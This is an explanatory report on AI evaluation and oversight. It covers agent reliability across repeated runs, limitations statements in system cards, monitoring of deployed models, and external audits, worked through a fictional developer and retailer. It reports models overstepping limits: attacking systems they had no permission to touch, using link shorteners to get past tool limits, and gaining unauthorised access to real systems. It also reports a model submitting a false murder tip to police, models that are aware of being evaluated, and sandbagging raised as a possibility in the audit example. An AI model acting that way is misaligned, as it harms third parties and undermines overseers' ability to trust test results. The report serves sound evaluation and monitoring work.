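Inconsistency matters more for agents, because a failed attempt can result in a wrong refund or a deleted file. Gonzalez-Pumariega, Agashe and colleagues repeatedly ran agents on OSWorld, a set of tasks on a simulated desktop computer (*On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents*, 2026). An agent based on GPT-5 solved about 78% of the tasks at least once in ten attempts, but only about 36% in all ten. On the roughly 42% that it solved in some attempts but not all, the result of a single run would have depended on chance.

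They also ran three models three times each. The last column below cubes the average success rate, which gives the share of tasks a model would be expected to solve in all three runs if every task were equally hard and every run independent.

| Model | Average success per run | Tasks solved in all three runs | Expected if tasks were equally hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 57.6% | 45.4% | 19% |
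| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 70.2% | 61.2% | 35% |
| Kimi 2.5 | 50.8% | 35.7% | 13% |

The agents were more consistent than this simple calculation predicts because they tended to fail the same tasks each time, so readers cannot work out reliability from an average score. Princeton University researchers told NIST that an operator can plan around an agent that always fails the same tasks, but not one with the same average score that fails different tasks on each run. The researchers want evaluators to publish how much results vary on each task.

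Some of the inconsistency came from the instructions. When Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues rewrote the tasks to make the criteria for success explicit, the share that GPT-5 solved in all three runs rose from 45.4% to 57.6%. Removing randomness from the models' word choices made two smaller models more reliable but a third model less so. Cosmetic changes to the desktop lowered Claude's share from 61.2% to 55.7%. Reliability scores can therefore partly reflect how clearly the tasks are written, and they may not hold when the screen layout changes.

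*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) extended the study behind the Princeton comment to 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026, again running each task five times. It used twelve metrics to measure whether an agent behaves the same way in each run, copes with rephrased instructions and technical faults, predicts when it is likely to fail, and avoids serious harm when it fails.

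Their measure of consistent outcomes is the average of (2p − 1)² over all tasks, where p is the share of runs that succeed. A task run five times scores 1 if all runs succeed or all fail, 0.36 if four succeed, and 0.04 if three succeed. The average remained low for all 15 models, and smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Overall reliability improved slightly, mostly on τ-bench, which simulates customer service, and barely on GAIA, which tests general assistants. However, newer models broke fewer rules, and their confidence in their answers matched their success rates better.

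The study used only two benchmarks, with one harness for each, and just 26 tasks from τ-bench because others contained errors. A single run at 70% on 26 tasks would have a confidence interval of about 18 points either way, and repeating the same tasks would narrow it only partly. The results are good evidence that accuracy and reliability can diverge, but weaker evidence about which model is more reliable.

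Rabanser and colleagues average three of their four groups of metrics into an overall score, leaving out safety so that good behaviour in most runs cannot hide a rare disaster. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) avoids a combined score and recommends setting a minimum for each metric before the runs begin. Separate minimums are a better basis for approving an agent, since high consistency should not offset forbidden payments.

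### What a limitations statement should contain

Confidence intervals cover chance variation, but a leaked answer key or a model that fails on purpose can move a score far outside its interval. The limitations statement has to cover every source of error that the interval leaves out. For each one, readers need to know whether it could raise or lower the result and how it affects the conclusion. Two system cards from September 2026 provide good examples.

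A statement of limitations should start with untested uses, especially those where the developer already suspects a problem. OpenAI measured how often GPT-6 Astra tried to contact other agents, but according to the model's card, the measurements exclude messages between agents working for the same user in the same Codex harness. OpenAI had noticed such messages in internal testing. The low reported rates therefore do not apply to a customer who runs several agents this way.

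Elicitation gaps usually make a capability score a lower bound. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two configurations of one model, describes such a gap in tests of biological and chemical weapons skills. Red-teamers generally used an earlier version without the usual training to refuse harmful requests. Anthropic suspected that this version showed some scientific weaknesses more strongly than the final model, and concluded that these concerns "modestly reduce our level of confidence". It had relied partly on those weaknesses to conclude that the model could not replace a rare weapons expert. If the test version exaggerated them, the final model is closer to that threshold than it appeared. Anthropic saw similar weaknesses in the final model, but still restricted access to some biological abilities.

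Testers' access can be limited by time, by model version and by what they can see. Apollo had three days to test Astra, and could read its reasoning on two of them. In 41.1% of samples at the second-highest reasoning setting, the model expressed awareness that it was being evaluated. According to OpenAI's card, Apollo concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour, including a 0.17% rate of false labels, were not substantial evidence about the model's alignment in either direction. Without that caveat, readers might have found these rates much more reassuring.

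The statement should also include any doubts about a test's validity that the evaluator could not resolve. When Anthropic tested whether Mythos 5.1 could run an online influence campaign, a version without safeguards scored within the range associated with a danger threshold. But the test appeared too easy to separate strong models, and the targets were simulated people, so Anthropic called the result inconclusive. An inconclusive result is not a pass, because the model may still have the dangerous capability. Anthropic also doubted that its test of evading DNA screening indicated whether the designs would work in a laboratory, and it plans to drop that test.

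Expiry conditions specify when the conclusion stops applying. Useful conditions include a fixed date and events such as a new model version, a much better harness or a published jailbreak. OpenAI warns that its policies, graders and datasets change, so readers should generally not compare scores in the Astra card with those in older cards. Customers cannot tell from this warning when to stop relying on the Astra results themselves.

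### Boilerplate and limitations that narrow a claim

A limitation is boilerplate if it would fit any model report. The Astra card notes that "evals are subject to some variation" when it compares models on difficult prompts. This is true of every evaluation and doesn't help readers judge whether a two-point difference is meaningful. No claim in the card would change if OpenAI deleted it. The card's section on jailbreaks is more helpful because it gives 95% confidence intervals.

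The same card states a limitation much better for a test of whether Astra would cheat at hacking exercises. OpenAI planted a second copy of the answer in nearby systems that the model had no permission to attack. Astra's predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, attacked them in 55.4% of runs at the highest reasoning setting, and Astra never did. OpenAI explains that the test covers two planted services in unusually hard exercises and therefore "provides limited evidence about other tasks". A reader may conclude that Astra is less likely than Sol to take this shortcut, but not that it stays within its permissions in general.

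The UK AI Security Institute's contribution to the card falls between the two. Its limitations paragraph warns, as most testers could, that simulated tests may not reflect real behaviour and that its evaluations covered only "a small band of undesired behaviors". Elsewhere, however, the institute explains a limitation specific to one of its results. Astra attacked simulated outside software projects, and often considered whether its surroundings were simulated. If it attacked only when it correctly recognised a simulation, the test would be notably weaker evidence that it would attack real projects. The institute was running further experiments to find out whether this was the case.

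The developer with the ten simulated networks can now write its own statement. The model took over none of them in 50 attempts, but the attempts are not independent, because it made five on each network. Counting each network as one trial gives a 95% upper bound of 1 − 0.05^(1/10), or about 26%, on the share of similar networks the model would take over. Only eight of the ten are known to be possible to take over, and counting only those raises the bound to about 31%. Both bounds assume that the networks are a fair sample of those at small companies. All other details in the table are invented.

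| Part | Limitation | Effect on the conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Untested uses | No one trained the model further before the test | The claim covers only the model as released |
| Elicitation gaps | One engineer built the only harness, in two weeks | The model may be more capable than the test suggests |
| Access limits | No outside tester has had the version without safeguards | Readers depend on the developer's own work |
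| Unresolved validity concerns | Two networks may be impossible, and the model may have recognised the test and failed on purpose | The bound is 31%, and it holds only if the model was trying |
| Expiry conditions | 1 June 2027, any change to the model, or a public harness that performs better | The developer must repeat the test before relying on the result again |

Version 1.3 took control of none of the eight networks in five attempts on each. If it was trying, it could probably take over no more than 31% of similar networks with the same harness and budget. The claim this evidence supports is much narrower than the original one and is a weak basis for publishing the weights.

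## Monitoring after release and re-testing after changes

The fictional developer's result expires on 1 June 2027, or sooner if the model changes or a better harness appears, so somebody has to watch for those events. Suppose the developer keeps the weights private and sells access to version 1.3 from its own servers, and a retailer uses the model to answer customers' questions about refunds. (The retailer and its figures are invented.) Both companies then rely on tests that ended before the retailer's customers began using the model.

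### What makes an old result unreliable

A new model version puts every earlier result in doubt, including results on abilities the developer did not mean to change. Customers may not notice the change, since two versions can share a name, as two versions of GPT-5.6 Sol did in August. A new harness or a higher token limit mainly affects capability scores, because users may get more out of the model than the testers did. New safeguards change the results of jailbreak tests and can make the model refuse tasks in capability tests.

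Some evaluation results become outdated even though the model has not changed. Someone may publish a jailbreak that the original testers did not know about. A retailer may let a model that explains refunds issue them as well, so that a wrong answer costs money. The users may also change, and a mistake that would be minor for an adult customer may be serious for a child.

Even without any of these changes, a system can behave differently in use than it did in tests. In *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026) point out that controlled tests cannot reproduce the variety of real interactions. They reviewed 87 papers for NIST and drew on three workshops held in 2025.

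Repeating every test after every change would be too expensive, because the network test alone could use 5 billion tokens. The developer and the retailer can agree beforehand which tests each change requires.

| Trigger | What to re-test |
|---|---|
| New model version | Every test that the release decision relied on |
| New harness, tools or token limit | Capability tests, in the new setup |
| Changed safeguards | Jailbreak tests, and the number of refusals in capability tests |
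| New use | Tasks drawn from that use, before it begins |
| New attack method | The current version, using that attack |
| New group of users | The error rate within that group |
| A fixed date | A short version of every test |

The fixed date is there to catch changes that nobody noticed. AIUC-1, a certification standard for AI agents, requires retesting every quarter.

The retailer cannot see what happens on the developer's servers, but it can ask the model the same 500 questions every night. Suppose the score falls from 80% to 77%. If the retailer treats the two scores as unrelated, the drop is little more than one standard error and could easily be chance. But when it compares the answers question by question, it finds that 25 correct answers have become wrong and 10 wrong ones have become correct. If changes in either direction were equally likely, a split at least this uneven would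 occur only about 2% of the time. Because nightly testing creates many chances for a false alarm, the retailer should repeat the test before it complains to the developer.

Rao and colleagues list drift, a gradual change in a system's inputs or performance, as one of the barriers to good monitoring. They do not measure how often hosted models change, so a customer who needs to know has to run their own test.

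### The parts of a monitoring plan

A monitoring plan should name the number to watch, the people responsible and the action they will take. One participant in the NIST workshops complained that it was unclear what the plan was once someone had detected an anomaly. The retailer's plan might look like this.

| Part | The retailer's plan |
|---|---|
| What to sample | 400 conversations a week, chosen at random |
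| Who labels | Two staff members who did not choose the system check each answer against the refund policy; a third settles disagreements |
| Alarm limit | 17 errors in a week, or one serious error, such as revealing another customer's data |
| Whom to tell | The head of customer service on the same day, and the developer within two days |
| What to do | After a serious error, switch the system off. After 17 errors, check the labels, run the 500 fixed questions and send refund queries to staff until someone finds the cause |
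| What to log | The conversations, labels, model version, prompt and refund policy in force, and every alarm, including those that staff dismissed |

The sample has to be random because complaints and pop-up surveys are skewed. Workshop participants told NIST that most people ignore the surveys and those who reply tend to be unhappy. The developer needs to hear about alarms because it may otherwise never learn how its model performs in a shop. Some laws also set deadlines for reporting serious incidents to the authorities.

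The log of dismissed alarms is easy to leave out, but without it an auditor can't tell whether a year had no warnings or had six that the head of customer service explained away.

This plan mostly covers what Rao and colleagues call functionality, meaning whether the system still works as intended. They list five other things to monitor: the infrastructure, how people interact with the system, security, compliance and large-scale impacts. The retailer could monitor the infrastructure with ordinary software that tracks outages and delays. It would be harder to find out whether customers understood the answers. That subject took up a larger share of the workshop comments than of the literature.

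### Setting the alarm limit

In its first months, the retailer's reviewers found errors in 2% of conversations, or an average of 8 in each weekly sample of 400. The standard error is:

√(0.02 × 0.98 / 400) = 0.007, or 0.7 percentage points

An alarm set three standard errors above the baseline has a threshold of 2% + 3 × 0.7% = 4.1%, or 16.4 errors, so it goes off at 17. If the error rate stays at 2%, chance alone will produce 17 or more errors about once in 300 weeks. Staff will therefore spend very little time investigating false alarms, but the alarm will be slow to detect a moderate rise in the error rate.

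| True error rate | Average errors in 400 | Chance of an alarm each week | Average wait for an alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 8 | 0.3% | About 300 weeks |
| 3% | 12 | 10% | 10 weeks |
| 4% | 16 | 43% | 2.3 weeks |
| 5% | 20 | 78% | 1.3 weeks |

If the model handled 50,000 conversations a week and its error rate rose to 3%, about 5,000 more customers would get wrong answers during the average ten-week wait for an alarm. Lowering the weekly limit to 13 errors would cut the wait to between two and three weeks, but would cause a false alarm about every 16 weeks. The retailer could also set a second limit of 49 errors in 1,600 over four weeks. This would have a 46% chance of detecting a rise to 3% in those four weeks, compared with 34% for the existing weekly limit.

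An average can also hide a severe problem in a small group. If 20 of the 400 conversations are in Spanish, and the error rate in Spanish jumps from 2% to 30%, the overall rate rises only to 3.4%. The alarm would go off in about one week in five. To protect Spanish speakers, the retailer would need to sample more of their conversations and set a separate limit for the error rate in Spanish.

Rare failures are even harder to detect. If the model revealed another customer's address once in 100,000 conversations, it would happen about every two weeks, but a year of samples would have only a 19% chance of including a case. The rule that a single serious error triggers an alarm is sensible, but it works only if someone sees the error.

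The baseline also needs to be set carefully. If the true rate had been 2.5% from the start, false alarms would occur about every 39 weeks, and staff might learn to ignore them. The alarm also misses errors that reviewers do not recognise, so the weekly count might even fall if a new version of the model explained its mistakes more convincingly.

### A changed system or a changed test

Before attributing a changed score to the model, the evaluator has to check that the test hasn't changed. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) is a good example of how to handle a deliberate change. In January, METR enlarged its task suite from 170 to 228 tasks by adding 73 and removing 15. It also updated 53 others, some because they were confusing, easy to cheat on or wrongly scored. At the same time, it moved from Vivaria, its own evaluation software, to Inspect, which the UK AI Security Institute developed.

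METR then re-estimated 14 of the 33 models it had measured before and published the old and new figures side by side. The table gives some of the time horizons at 50% reliability.

| Model | Old version of the test | New version | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (1106 version) | 8.5 minutes | 3.6 minutes | −57% |
| o3 | 94 minutes | 121 minutes | +29% |
| GPT-5 | 138 minutes | 214 minutes | +55% |
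| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 minutes | 320 minutes | +11% |

METR attributes these differences mainly to the new tasks and to random variation between runs. GPT-5's time horizon was 16 times GPT-4's on the old version of the test and 59 times on the new one. Comparing GPT-5's new figure with GPT-4's old one gives a ratio of 25, which matches neither version's result. For models released since 2023, the time horizon doubled every 165 days on the old version and every 131 days on the new one, although the two calculations used slightly different sets of models.

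To find out how much the software mattered, METR ran five models on the old tasks in both Vivaria and Inspect. GPT-4o and o3 did significantly better in Vivaria, probably because its harness suited them. On the new tasks, three models showed very small differences between the two. Because METR changed one thing at a time, it could conclude that the software explained only a small part of the overall change.

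METR changed its test suite because models were becoming too capable for the old one, although an unchanged suite would have made results easier to compare over time. The new suite has 31 tasks that take a person at least eight hours, up from 14, which makes the estimates for the strongest models more precise. For Claude Opus 4.5, the upper limit fell from 4.4 times the estimate to 2.3 times. METR acknowledges that the new tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulty, so the quantity it measures has changed a little. METR timed people on only 5 of the 31 long tasks and estimated how long the rest would take.

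A complete comparison was impossible because some older models were no longer publicly available. Evaluators who expect to change a test should therefore run the new version on old models before their developers withdraw them. METR did this with two models, but only for the new tasks, not the new software. Customers also can't count on an outside evaluator to re-test each new release, since METR warns that it may measure some models late and skip others.

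Under OpenAI's playbook, evaluators should report when their harness choices change between evaluations. The same rule should apply to monitoring. The retailer's error count depends on its reviewers and their instructions as well as on the model. If reviewers are newly instructed to mark an answer wrong when it omits the return deadline, recorded errors might rise from 8 a week to 15 without any change in the model. The retailer can check for this by having its reviewers relabel 200 stored conversations under the new instructions. It can also slip a few old conversations into each week's batch to see whether the reviewers have become stricter or more lenient.

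### A false tip found ten weeks later

Monitoring matters during tests as well as after release, because an agent with internet access can affect people who have nothing to do with the test. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), published on 9 October, describes four kinds of behaviour:

- exploiting a basic software flaw to run commands on a server
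- submitting a sensitive form on a real website
- getting around a restriction to reach data that required a token or a fee
- using link-shortening services to get past limits on the model's web tool.

Some of the websites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic judged that the cases it had found did minimal harm. Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the company described most of the cases as "persistence", meaning that the model works around a restriction when it cannot finish a task.

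In the best-known case, Claude Haiku 4.5 had to invent and perform tasks on randomly chosen web pages. On a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders, it filled in the tip form and wrote that it remembered seeing someone who matched the description, although the site contained no description, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic* (2026).

ABC News' *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* (2026) reports that an Anthropic model sent police a false tip about an unsolved Philadelphia murder on 18 July. Anthropic found the tip on 28 September and told the police on 7 October. The police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting the incident "unacceptable". Anthropic took 72 days to find the tip and another nine to notify the police, so faster reporting alone could have shortened the delay by at most nine days.

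The tip went to spam and never reached the homicide investigators. Police officials did not explain why, so Anthropic could not have relied on this as a safeguard.

Anthropic had told the model not to log in, create accounts, enter personal data, buy anything or submit anything destructive, but had not forbidden it to submit forms. A monitor that only looked for breaches of these instructions might therefore have missed the false murder tip. It would have been safer to log every form the model submitted to an outside site and have someone review the log each day. An error rate would have been useless here because even one such tip is unacceptable.

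Anthropic responded by cutting off live internet access for all its internal evaluations. Bot Mutiny quotes Anthropic as saying that its monitoring must "reliably catch behaviors like these" before it restores access. This condition is vague, but Anthropic could make it precise by planting known examples in the logs and counting how many its monitor finds. If the monitor found all of 100 independent examples, the rule of three would put its miss rate at no more than about 3% for cases of that kind.

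### Searching for rare harms

*An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) covers four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems during cyber tests. A faulty setup had connected the models to the open internet, although their instructions described a simulation without internet access. Anthropic found three of the cases by using an AI agent to search about 141,000 transcripts. The search missed a set of transcripts containing the fourth case, from January. That set came to light in August, when staff were gathering material for METR.

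Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access, such as web addresses. This flagged 9.2 million, or about 2%, which Claude reviewed. The review found the four known cases again and no others as severe.

Even a random sample of a million of these transcripts would have had less than a 1% chance of including any of the four cases, so a targeted search is the only practical way to find harms this rare. But a targeted search depends on its first filter, and Anthropic's would miss a case that left none of the signs it looked for. Reviewing a random sample of the other 472 million transcripts would show whether the filter often missed such cases, though not whether it had missed one or two. Claude may also share the blind spots of the Claude models it reviews, though it did find all four known cases, which is some reassurance.

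### Privacy and missing answers

Anthropic was searching records of its own tests and training, but a company that monitors customers' conversations has to respect their privacy, which limits what it can keep and who can read it. Removing names may not be enough, because times and details of an agent's activities can still identify the person who used it. Rao and colleagues cite researchers who describe a trade-off between privacy and detail. The retailer's reviewers, for example, can't tell whether a refund was due without seeing the order, but the order shows who the customer is. The retailer could let two trained reviewers see the orders and give the developer only weekly totals. The developer would then know if errors had risen, but might not be able to find out why.

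For many uses, nobody knows the right answer when the model responds. Rao and colleagues quote a paper that describes the correct labels as "often delayed, costly, or entirely unavailable". The retailer can check answers against its written refund policy. An employer that uses a model to sort job applications will learn after some months how well the people it hired are doing, but it will never learn how the rejected applicants would have done. If the model began to reject good candidates, the employer's records might show no change. The employer could ask experienced recruiters to assess a random sample of rejected applications without seeing the model's decisions. This would measure how often the model agrees with recruiters, who also make mistakes, but it would at least reveal a sudden change.

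## How an external auditor tests the record

The fictional developer's limitations statement admits that no outside tester has had the version of its model without safeguards. Before it publishes the weights, its board wants an outside opinion, so the company hires an auditor. (The developer's audit is invented. The standards and organisations named here are real.)

The developer and the auditor first agree on the scope. The developer asks her to confirm that version 1.3 took control of none of the ten simulated networks in 50 attempts. She could do this in a few days by checking files, but the result would still be true if the harness was poor or the model had failed on purpose. The board needs to know whether the model can take over a small company's network, so the auditor insists on investigating that question, which includes examining the harness and running the sandbagging check that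 the developer never did. She also refuses a clause that would let the company block her report.

### What makes criteria suitable

ISAE 3000, accountants' international standard for assurance on subjects other than past financial accounts, requires an auditor to use suitable criteria that readers of the report can see. The table applies the standard's five characteristics of suitable criteria to the specification the developer wrote before its test.

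| Characteristic | Meaning | The developer's specification |
|---|---|---|
| Relevance | The criteria produce information that helps readers decide | Good: control of a network bears directly on publishing the weights |
| Completeness | They omit nothing that could reasonably change readers' decisions | Weak: they exclude further training by other people |
| Reliability | Different auditors would reach reasonably consistent results | Good for the scoring program, weaker for deciding whether a success came from a simulator fault |
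| Neutrality | They are free from bias | Doubtful: the developer chose the networks and the threshold |
| Understandability | Readers can understand them | Good, once the report explains what "control" means |

A company may write its own criteria if they are suitable. This specification was written before the results, which helps. The developer's first claim, about "limited" capabilities, would have failed on reliability because it was vague.

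### Documents that could serve as criteria

A published standard would be more neutral than the developer's own specification, but none of the current candidates covers the whole record.

NIST's AI 800-2 is the closest match for the test protocol. An auditor could use it to check whether the developer documented its settings and made only claims that the evidence supports. But it is voluntary guidance and still a draft, and two auditors might disagree about whether a company had followed one of its practices. To audit against it, they would have to name the January 2026 edition and turn the relevant practices into questions with definite answers. In July 2025, NIST also published an outline for a "zero draft" on AI testing, evaluation, verification and validation. That document is even less ready for an auditor to use, because a zero draft is a starting text for the bodies that write formal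 standards.

ISO/IEC 42001, published in 2023, sets requirements for an AI management system, meaning the policies, responsibilities, risk assessments and internal reviews an organisation uses to control its work on AI. Certification bodies already audit companies against it. However, it does not prescribe how to test a model or what score is acceptable, so a certified company could meet every requirement and still publish a score from a flawed benchmark.

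In a SOC 2 report, an accountant gives an opinion on a service company's controls over security and, if the company chooses, over availability, processing integrity, confidentiality and privacy. A Type 1 report covers the design of the controls on a given date. A Type 2 report also covers whether they worked over a period of months.

AIUC-1 was written to complement such reports. It leaves general security controls largely to standards like SOC 2 and adds requirements specific to AI agents, including regular technical tests. The retailer with the refund model might ask for both, to help it judge whether the developer protects stored conversations (SOC 2) and whether anyone has tested the agent for false or harmful answers (AIUC-1). Neither would show how often the model misstates the retailer's refund policy.

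The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which created the AIUC-1 standard, also sells insurance for AI agents. It gains when more companies adopt the standard, but it has a reason to be strict because it loses money when an agent it insures causes damage.

The auditor in the example uses the developer's specification to judge the result and the NIST draft to judge the documentation. She states this in her report, along with the weaknesses of both.

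### How much confidence an opinion deserves

Assurance standards distinguish two levels of confidence. For reasonable assurance, the auditor does enough work to make the risk of a wrong conclusion acceptably low, and states her conclusion positively: "In our opinion, the claim is accurate in all material respects." For limited assurance, she does less work, accepts a higher risk, and says only that she found nothing to make her believe the claim is materially wrong. If she finds a sign that it may be, she has to investigate. US accountants call a reasonable assurance engagement an examination and a limited assurance engagement a review.

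An auditor who checks fewer logs is more likely to find no errors, so readers can easily miss the difference between a limited search and a thorough one. Suppose five of the developer's 50 logs contain a serious error. An auditor who reads ten logs at random has a 69% chance of including at least one of the five, and one who reads 25 has a 97% chance. The standards do not set such percentages, and an auditor also has to recognise an error when she sees it, but a reader of the published opinion should know which kind of search she carried out.

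Brundage and colleagues propose AI Assurance Levels, which depend mainly on how much the auditor has to take the company's word for and how much of the company the audit covers.

| Level | What the auditor does | Status in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Relies heavily on information from the company, and mainly assesses a particular system | The peak of current practice, and the proposed baseline for all frontier AI |
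| AAL-2 | Sees more non-public information, relies less on the company's statements, and assesses risks across the company | A near-term goal for the most advanced developers |
| AAL-3 | Takes still less for granted, and covers the full range of relevant systems, processes and risks | Not yet feasible |
| AAL-4 | Can rule out deception by the company large enough to matter | Not yet feasible |

The levels rate the audit rather than the company, so a company can fail an audit at any level. The scheme is useful mainly for preventing an AAL-1 audit from being taken for a stronger one. After its first review of an Anthropic risk report in 2025, METR conceded that its practices would not have withstood a developer trying to game the process.

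Many of the people who wrote the proposal work for organisations that test, certify or insure AI systems, including METR, Apollo Research, UL Solutions and the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company. Some of these organisations would gain from a larger market for audits, which is a reason to scrutinise the recommendations about funding and adoption. However, the proposed levels would also expose weak work by the same organisations.

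### Terms that protect an evaluator's independence

Financial auditors have professional rules on independence, but organisations that test AI models have had to write their own. Several did so together in AEF-1, a standard from the AI Evaluator Forum. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) describes AEF-1 as a set of minimum operating conditions for external evaluations. One condition is that evaluators have enough technical access to assess the characteristics they are testing.

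SecureBio, which helped write AEF-1, has published an account of how it applies the standard. It asks developers for a version of the model as close as possible to the one they will release, and for another without safety filters or safety training. If it thinks its access was insufficient, it says so in its public report. It sometimes asks for-profit firms to cover the cost of an assessment and sometimes accepts no funding. It discloses which, and it never takes money that depends on the results.

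Developers see SecureBio's reports before publication and can point out confidential business information, but they cannot remove a result because it is unfavourable. SecureBio withholds material that could help someone cause biological harm, and states whether the redactions materially affect its conclusions. Where publication is appropriate, it issues its own report or statement alongside the developer's, so that the developer cannot present a finding out of context. It corrects its errors publicly. This is SecureBio's own account, which an outsider would still want to check against a few actual contracts.

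The AI Evaluator Forum's September 2026 letter is about embedded evaluators, who work inside a company for weeks or months. Besides the conditions on ownership and pay, the signatories want:

- no other significant commercial business between the evaluator and the company
- several evaluation organisations at each company, which may disclose where they disagree with one another or with its staff
- direct communication with the company's board
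- redactions only to protect critical interests in intellectual property, customers' information, privacy, security or public safety, through a process with a time limit
- protection from retaliatory lawsuits, and funding that survives an unflattering report
- access equal to that of senior employees who do comparable risk assessments, except to customers' and other third parties' sensitive data.

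The heads of several evaluation companies signed the letter, and their companies would probably get more work if developers agreed to it. The conditions are still sensible. The one on retaliation deserves more attention than it usually gets, because a developer can punish an evaluator without suing it, by choosing another one next time.

### How much access the auditor needs

Charnock and colleagues divide access into model access, information about the model, and time. They combine the first two into three levels.

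| Level | Model access | Information | When it might be suitable |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Black-box: the evaluator sends prompts and reads the outputs | Minimal | A minor update, or a new model with low systemic risk |
| AL2 | Grey-box: the evaluator also sees some internals, such as the probabilities the model gives to possible next tokens | Substantial | A significant jump in capability |
| AL3 | White-box: the evaluator sees the model's internal workings in full and can train it further | Comprehensive | A step-change in capability, or a release decision that depends on the result |

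The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for "appropriate" access without defining the term. The code allows for best practice, the state of the art or more innovative processes. Charnock and colleagues match these to AL1, AL2 and AL3, based on their own reading of the code.

More time lets evaluators design their own tests, fix faults and rerun doubtful cases. Apollo Research and the UK AI Security Institute had less than a week to evaluate Claude Sonnet 4.5. Charnock and colleagues describe a range from evaluations this short to ones that last more than 20 working days.

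The auditor in the example asks for AL3 because she wants to train version 1.3 briefly on network attacks and then repeat some of the tests. A large improvement would mean either that the model had been holding back in the earlier tests or that a little training was enough to make it dangerous. The board would need to know either way. The developer refuses, saying that such access might expose its methods.

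That worry is often reasonable. Charnock and colleagues note that evaluators could use token probabilities to work out details of a model's design, or misuse a version that doesn't refuse requests. Evaluators who work for several companies might also unintentionally carry know-how between them. Companies can reduce these risks with temporary accounts, logs of every file opened, and rooms where auditors read documents without taking copies. But this developer plans to publish the weights, after which anyone could train the model further, so secrecy is a poor reason to stop the auditor from doing so first.

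### From the evidence to the opinion

The auditor starts with the reported result and works back. She checks that the specification was written before the first run and that all 50 logs come from version 1.3. Then she runs the scoring program again on the saved files, which is the easiest kind of re-performance because it needs no new attempts.

The auditor reads 25 randomly chosen logs, plus the log of the one success that the developer excluded as a simulator fault. That decision involved judgement and favoured the company, so it deserves more scrutiny than a random sample would give it. She reproduces the fault and agrees with the developer.

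Finally, she has the model make one new attempt on each of the ten networks, using her own harness. This could use up to a billion tokens. The model takes control of one network.

The developer might have reported its own test honestly. A model that succeeds in 2% of independent attempts has a 36% chance of failing all 50 (0.98⁵⁰). The auditor had about an 18% chance of seeing at least one success in ten attempts at that rate, and her harness may have been better than the developer's. But one genuine takeover disproves the developer's claim that the model could not do this under strong elicitation.

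The auditor sends the company her draft findings. Brundage and colleagues recommend giving companies a structured chance to correct factual errors but no influence over the conclusions.

| Finding | Developer's response | Effect on the opinion |
|---|---|---|
| The reported scores match the logs | Agrees | The record is accurate |
| The discarded success came from a simulator fault | Agrees | None |
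| The model took control of one network with the auditor's harness | The harness used a method published after the company's test | The claim is wrong |
| Nobody has tested the model after further training | Refused access to protect its methods | The opinion cannot cover this risk |

The response to the third finding is a fair defence of the developer's engineers, but it does not change the audit opinion, because attackers can also read about the new method.

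Accountants call an opinion qualified if a problem affects only part of a claim, and adverse if the problem is so serious that readers should not rely on the claim. If the auditor cannot get enough evidence to form a view, she disclaims an opinion. Here she gives an adverse opinion on the claim and a positive one on the accuracy of the record. The published report should include both opinions, the scope, the criteria, the level of assurance, the access she had, her fee and the company's responses. The weights stay private under the developer's own threshold.

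### METR at Anthropic

METR's work on AI-driven research at Anthropic is the best recent example of an outside body examining a developer's claims in depth. *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) reports that the work took about two and a half full-time staff from 12 August to 29 October and included around fifteen interviews. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a passage from METR's report showing that the evaluators saw metrics on several stages of training, the compute used for each, benchmark scores for unreleased models, and forecasts for a future model.

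According to Brinsa, METR neither requested nor received access to try the unreleased models itself. It had exceptional access to information but less access to those models than a customer has to a public one. This suited the question, which was how fast the company was progressing. Anthropic could also decline individual requests, so METR could not have ruled out deception. On Brundage and colleagues' scale, the work probably went deeper than AAL-1 but covered too little of the company for AAL-2.

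METR re-performed some simple calculations in its review of the August risk report. Using figures from the confidential version, it calculated that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied an acceleration of 1.97. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more than saying the figure was below two. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports METR's conclusion that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring".

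For its own estimate, METR used Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks. METR estimated that Anthropic's scores had risen about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). Different choices in the analysis gave results from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4. One explanation for the lower figure is that Anthropic's earlier scores understated its models, which would make the later rise look too steep.

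Most of the team settled on a factor of 2, partly because of evidence that readers cannot see, though a true figure of 1.3 or 3 would not have surprised them. They gave little weight to informal polls in which staff said the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work, because a person can work much faster while the company still waits for a training run to finish.

METR agreed that Anthropic could redact any non-public information from the published assessment. In return, METR could disclose that redactions had been made and whether its findings depended on the redacted material. METR published its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that mattered most to those conclusions. Anthropic said it wanted to withhold confidential details that might help its competitors speed up.

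Brinsa reports that Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. He argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other companies how to go faster. This is plausible, particularly as Anthropic's chief executive had called in September for the industry to slow down. It is also convenient for a company that was preparing to sell shares and wanted to keep its lead. Concern about speeding up the industry and commercial self-interest would justify removing many of the same passages, so an outsider cannot tell which one decided a borderline case.

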